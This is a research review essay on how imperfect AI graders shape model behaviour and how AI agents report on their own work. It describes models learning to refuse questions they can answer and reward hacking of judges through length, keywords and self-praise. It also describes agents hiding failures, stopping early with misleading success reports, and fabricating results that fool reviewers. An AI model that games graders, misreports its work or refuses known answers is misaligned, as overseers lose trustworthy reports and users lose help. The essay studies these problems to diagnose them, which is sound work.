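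The models had mostly learned to repeat wrong answers they already gave occasionally. If a model gave a particular wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts before training, and the grader rewarded that answer, it became the model's final answer 26% of the time for Qwen and 21% for Llama. If the grader did not reward it, this happened only 0.5% of the time. Memorising also depended on seeing the same question again, and further training steps without extra repeats barely increased it.

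The 9% figure excludes mistakes that judges share, because it compares each judge with the others. When Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that made random errors, 26% of the effect carried over. They attribute half to two thirds of the shared part to the form of the answer and the kind of question. The higher figure matters more for approval training, because shared errors fool other judges too.

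A lenient judge also did some general harm. After training with the Qwen judge at its usual threshold, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. It made the extra errors because it failed to learn when to abstain. *Checking the Checkers* reports similar general harm in mathematics, where researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy on five tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

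Correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with untrained ones that answered each question 32 times and abstained where the answers disagreed most. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored on average 0.8 points lower than the untrained ones, and models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher. The better-informed graders' knowledge led to about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

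These results may depend on the training method, which included a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training changed 8–17% of answers to new questions with the penalty and 22–94% without it. In two runs without the penalty and with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 39%.

### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

Seventeen of the 750 questions in one training set asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected Rome because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right, and the threshold was above 98%.

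Yue and Vance then tested Llama on 270 other former states. Before training, it could name 187 of their capitals, including those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187, but it still named nearly all of the 65 present-day capitals on the test. Qwen refused to give 82% of the former capitals it could name before training.

Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the researchers used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that the models abstained equally often, Llama refused 50% of the former-capital questions and Qwen refused 19%.

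To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts, changed only those on the twelve, and trained Llama again. The judge was a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key would. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals it had known when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Each figure is an average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively. In a similar test with a strict grader, rejecting just four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

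The trained model also distinguished more sharply than its judge between former and present-day states. A judge based on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Llama retained its knowledge of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with strict judges correctly answered 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had refused to answer.

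The same pattern appeared with questions asking which country a place is in. Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the new questions whose answers they had reliably known, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. This extra loss disappeared when the judges were only as strict as the answer key, so it is weaker evidence of a problem at ordinary settings than the result for capitals.

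### Why overall figures hide the loss

Former capitals made up about 2% of the training questions, so a model can refuse to answer nearly all of them without much change in its overall results. Strict judges changed which known answers the models refused to give, but the models refused about the same number as those trained with random rejections. The rates were 25.5 per 100 new questions with strict judges and 26.6 with random rejections.

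A developer could easily choose a setting that causes this problem. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key would, Llama scored 81 out of 100 on new questions, compared with 82 at the judge's usual threshold, and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused to answer questions about 42% of the former capitals it had known. The loss ranged from 10% to 68% over five runs, and two of the four judges tested at this setting caused hardly any loss.

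The loss is partly visible in the overall figures. In the experiment that changed only the twelve verdicts, rejection lowered the model's score on new questions by 2.6 points, more than Yue and Vance had expected. But a developer would see that drop only by comparing two runs that differed in just those verdicts, and the drop would not show which questions the model had stopped answering.

Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers take the answers the untrained model gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. After training, developers should also break down refusals by kind of question.

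The researchers also tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. It rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave in at least 20 of 32 attempts, or "I don't know" if no answer was that common. On average, this grader worked as well as the answer key, and the models refused only 9–11% of the questions about former capitals. It did worse where the model was overconfident, so a developer still needs some labelled questions to decide how much agreement to require.

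### What a model can recognise in a new question

Yue and Vance explain the results by the information available to a model when it answers a new question. The grader is absent, and a past verdict on one answer gives no information about another. But the model can recognise the kind of question and control the form of its answer, so verdicts that depend on either of these can influence how it responds.

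The table gives the effect of each kind of grader error on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an unpredictable code | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges would reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers, including those that other judges accept too | 26% |
| Rejected right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
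| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

The best test of the explanation compares two graders that were deliberately set up to reject certain answers. One mostly rejected right answers to eight types of question, and most of the effect carried over to new questions. The other rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, so the model had no pattern to recognise, and only about 4% of the effect carried over.

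A judge's preference for length also carries over, because a model can write a longer answer to any question. One grader accepted every correct answer and 80% of wrong answers that were at least five words long. In all eight runs, the models also gave longer answers to new questions. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports the same tendency in longer writing, where more of the trained model's later outputs reached the maximum length when the judge favoured long responses.

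A judge's preference for a certain form can be useful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences and got right about a third of those it would previously have got wrong. But a smaller model, trained without the penalty for moving away from its starting point, gave the same invented sentence to 590 of 718 new questions because its judge accepted it.

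### Wrongful refusals and convincing errors

The judge rejected right answers and the model stopped giving them, so the lost capitals are not convincing errors. The result shows how easily a model can generalise from a few verdicts, but not that a model will learn to fabricate.

Yue and Vance did find a counterpart for wrong answers, though they could test it on only one set of questions, where strict judges still accepted enough wrong answers. In 18 of 20 comparisons between judges, models were more willing to answer new questions if their own judge would have accepted their wrong answer but the other judge would not. The models had apparently learned where guessing was likely to succeed. A model that guesses more often where its judge is lenient will produce more accepted errors, even if its wrong answers are no more convincing.

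The researchers also tested whether wrongful rejections carry over more than wrongful acceptances. The estimated difference was 4 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from −19 to +27, so the experiment could not show whether they do.

### Longer answers leave more to imitate

Yue and Vance's models could write at most 32 tokens, which left no room for an argument or a calculation. The researchers also tried to test the effect on open-ended requests that a model may refuse, but they couldn't because the judges' mistakes did not cluster in any category. Experiments with longer answers suggest that more of a judge's mistakes can carry over when the model shows its working.

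*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained small models to write full solutions to school arithmetic problems. In one case, a judge with 3 billion parameters scored a model with half a billion. On 200 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so by the end the judge must have accepted at least 88% of the wrong answers. Neither memorising nor filtering can explain this. The model probably carried over a way of writing solutions, although the experiment did not isolate which features persuaded the judge. A judge with 7 billion parameters was much harder to fool. Its acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

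Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a program that checked sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each sum appeared in only one training step, so memorising answers to earlier sums could not help. One version of the checker accepted any answer within a set margin of the correct answer, much like a rater who checks only that a total is about the right size. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and their true accuracy stopped improving before it reached the level of models trained with a correct checker. The researchers did not compare errors on the same sums before and after training, so filtering may explain some of this.

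When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, so an evaluator's initial error rate is a poor guide to the harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the damage was greater because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

In another version, the judge accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and mostly continued to reason correctly. When it was "python", they wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had adopted the whole style of answer that usually goes with the word. Egashira and colleagues found that phrases had the most influence if they were common before training or tended to appear in correct answers. The models stopped using rare phrases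 that went with poor answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with an AI judge. They gave extra reward for one feature at a time, such as certain words, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer's own quality. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings, taking 68 to 478 steps. It learned sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers. On instruction-following tasks, for example, it took 116 steps to exploit favoured words but 478 to exploit self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. The model rewarded for self-praise then scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the extra reward.

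A loophole specific to one task seems to do less harm on new tasks than one shared across many tasks. In Zhang's programming experiment, each task's weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time. This inflated the reward in training by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model did only 0.20 points worse than one trained with better tests. Research on random mistakes covers neither kind of loophole. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redrew the errors each time a task came up, and notes that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

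The most general pattern a grader can reward is being wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a grader designed to reward inaccurate answers in a narrow subject area. The models became increasingly misaligned, meaning that their bad behavior extended beyond that subject. The paper suggests that training may have drawn on something already present in the model. An ordinary judge pushes a model much less in that direction, because it rejects many wrong answers and rewards most right ones.

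## AI agents' reports on their own work

AI agents are language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then report what they did. Users read the report but seldom repeat the work, so an unfinished task with a good report can get the same approval as a finished one. If approval training makes errors more convincing outside the laboratory, agents' reports are a likely place to find such errors.

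### Greenblatt's experience with Claude agents

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, describes in detail how AI agents report on their own work. It draws mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The agents often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and made sloppy work look thorough. This happened most on large or difficult tasks whose results a program could not easily check.

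In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that can be interrupted partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but left the program using the old ones and added none of the interruptions. The existing tests still passed because they ran code the agent had not changed. In its report, the agent described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, the agent said it had not.

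Other agents left out failures they had seen. One ran a script to set up some new computers and reported only that the task was done, although the script had printed errors. Another built a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but accidentally included the result of an intermediate step in the questions. It presented a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but identified the flaw at once when asked if there were any issues.

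Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. These reviewers caught many problems, but the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when they had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When agents cheated, their runs tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt estimated that prompts and checks designed for each problem solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

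This account comes from one experienced user and includes few counts. Greenblatt saw cheating in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task, but did not know how widely that applied. The tasks were unusually hard, and the agents often ran for long periods without supervision, so people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see fewer of these problems. Anthropic has also released newer models since. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but expected them to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

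### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt tentatively calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to make work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it well, and suggests that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. A grader marks down an agent that tries a difficult part of a task and visibly fails, but may not notice if the agent skips that part without mentioning it. Training would then reward agents for skipping difficult work and not reporting that they skipped it.

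The same reasoning could explain why the agents avoided testing a whole program from start to finish and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. A full test may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, and Greenblatt guesses that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training.

The reweighting formula implies that if a grader gives finished work and work that only looks finished the same score, training leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If trying to finish the work also risks visible failure, training can favour skipping the work and making it look finished.

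Some of the early stopping may be due to the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached that limit. Greenblatt suggests that agents in training may have failed when they exceeded it, which would have rewarded finishing early. That would explain why an agent stops early, but not why its report doesn't mention the unfinished work.

The theory does not require that models plan to deceive. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and thinks the behaviour comes mostly from a jumble of habits that did well in training. But the training data and rewards are not public, so this explanation is an inference from how the finished models behave.

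### Could the agents tell that their work was bad?

A model that cannot judge its own work will also write misleading reports, whatever its training rewarded. Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples could reflect a lack of ability. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem in physics, where coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts by the main model, and 4 of 8 by two others, the results looked right but rested on reasoning that failed when conditions changed. An agent that believes its faulty explanation will report it confidently.

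Greenblatt's agents usually answered correctly when asked directly whether they had finished, which is the best evidence against this objection. The information was available to them, but they had left it out of the report.

An agent might, however, admit that a task is unfinished because a direct question implied it. Chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user asks "Are you sure?", and Greenblatt noticed that a model asked to look for issues sometimes assumed that there was one. Asking the same question after tasks that the agent had finished would show whether the question was responsible. If the agent seldom called those tasks unfinished, its admissions about unfinished work would show that it could tell the difference.

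Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work, and agents that did report failure tended to blame something outside their control. An agent that simply couldn't judge its work should sometimes report a success as a failure, so lack of ability alone does not explain this one-sided pattern. Lack of ability could explain it if combined with a habit of writing confidently, which a model might pick up from human text.

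### Research projects graded by the people who had done them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper, who knew the subject thoroughly, then graded the agent's version.

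Both rejected it. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote dense, unclear papers. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The reports were more candid than Greenblatt's account would suggest. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative findings. At the original deadline, they submitted their drafts with a note that their own AI reviewer had rated the work a "Weak Reject". Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

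The papers still contained unsupported claims. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents also cited the verdict of the most lenient AI reviewing tool in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. The agents' own reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' failures as a lack of creativity and judgement, though some of the paper's coauthors blame faulty reasoning or settling too early on one approach.

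The set-up may have encouraged honesty. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work. It also had several outside reviewing tools and a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The model was also newer than the ones Greenblatt had mostly used. The study can show that agents sometimes report disappointing results openly, but not how often, because it included only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

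Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found write-ups that overstated the models' results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that overoptimistic claims had to be toned down during the writing of a paper for which AI did nearly all the work, and which was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. Agents therefore overstate research results in some settings, but neither finding shows when in training they learned to do this.

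### What an auditor can learn from the paper alone

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an auditor can detect flaws in AI-written research from the finished paper. They used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write them up. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had the flaw. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper with the system's logs and code.

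| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the runs with the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The papers alone were almost useless to this auditor. It passed 56% of the sound projects and 53% of the flawed ones, an evidence ratio of about 1.05. With the logs and code, it passed 70% of the sound projects and 22% of the flawed ones, a ratio of 3.2.

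These figures come from the 2025 preprint. A later version appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that version as reporting an accuracy of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the underlying files. Both versions support the same conclusion.

The researchers planted some of the flaws because the two systems rarely or never trained on test data or chose misleading measures on their own. To plant cases of training on test data, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained nothing for an auditor to find. The figures therefore show how much a paper can conceal, but not how often agents produce flawed research or whether training taught them to conceal it.

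In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found misleading reports that nobody had planted. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. The researchers suspect that the system's internal feedback favoured quick ways to get high scores.

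Both systems also choose which of their experiments to pursue, and this choice can mislead readers even if training plays no part in it. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments to choose from, then swapped the test results so that the experiment with the worst results in development had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing that experiment to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. A system that runs many experiments and selects by test score will tend to report lucky results, much as best-of-N sampling selects answers that a judge overrates.

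Carelessness was common too. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any, and its choice of measures depended on the order in which the instructions mentioned them. Neither pattern makes the results look better. Liu, Wang and colleagues also summarise an audit of an earlier system, in which Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written papers. Unreliable work is enough to explain errors like these, unless they make results look successful more often than chance would.

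### Convincing fabrication without reviewers' feedback

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can write convincing false reports without training on their evaluators' verdicts, so such reports alone are not good evidence of what that training does. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to write research papers with no real experiments, using invented data and presentation tricks such as exaggerated gains and selective comparisons. AI reviewers often accepted the papers, and some gave an accepting score even after raising concerns about a paper's integrity.

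Schön learned from referees' comments what would satisfy them. GPT-5 received no comments or scores from these reviewers, but it could rely on what it had already learned about what a good paper looks like. The published papers in its training data had mostly satisfied human referees, so imitating them is a way to meet reviewers' expectations without feedback.

The study doesn't rule out that approval training contributed. GPT-5's training had already rewarded answers that evaluators liked, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare it with a version from before that training. They also told GPT-5 to fabricate, so their result shows what a capable model can do on request. Greenblatt, whose agents were told to do the work properly, is concerned with what agents do without being asked.

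### A comparison that could separate the causes

An agent might overstate its work for at least four reasons.

Published papers and project summaries mostly describe work that succeeded, so a model that imitates them may report success by default. A model may also report success because it cannot recognise a failure. In both cases, the model could write a misleading report even if no evaluator had rewarded it for doing so.

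Automatic tests could encourage bad work in a different way from human approval, because they reward code that passes regardless of what the agent reports. People or AI judges who read the reports can also reward their wording, including what they leave out. Greenblatt suggests that the agent in the conversion example may have kept the old functions partly because training had punished agents for changing tests or making them fail. In that case, its misleading report could have accurately described passing tests that checked the wrong thing.

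Testing finished agents on new tasks cannot separate these causes, because more capable agents fail at different tasks. A better test would have every model report on the same failures. Researchers could collect logs in which an agent visibly failed a task, then have versions of one model from successive stages of training write a report on each log. Even a model trained only to predict text could do this if the log ended with the opening words of a report. People would then read the reports and say whether they thought the task had succeeded. To check whether each version could recognise the failures, researchers would separately ask it a neutral question about each task, using equal numbers of failed and successful tasks.

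If imitation is the main cause, the earliest version of the model should already write reports that hide failures. If lack of ability is the cause, the misleading reports should mostly be about failures that the model also misses when asked. If a reward taught the model to overstate, readers should accept more reports on failed work after the training stage that introduced the reward, including some where the model can identify the failure.

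Developers often combine several rewards in one stage, so separating the effects of tests from those of approval would require extra training runs. One copy of the model could learn from automatic tests, another from the verdicts of people who read only the reports, and a third from whether each report matched its log. The third copy would be the control, like the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness.

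Greenblatt, Kirgis and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all studied finished models. Yao and colleagues compared stages of training in open models, but they measured sycophancy in short answers. Greenblatt discusses comparisons by laboratories, but these are between releases. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin. Even if reports improve from one release to the next, the models may differ in size, data and every stage of training, so researchers cannot tell from the improvement which stage made earlier agents overstate their work. A laboratory that has kept the intermediate versions of a model could compare their reports on the same failed tasks without training anything new.
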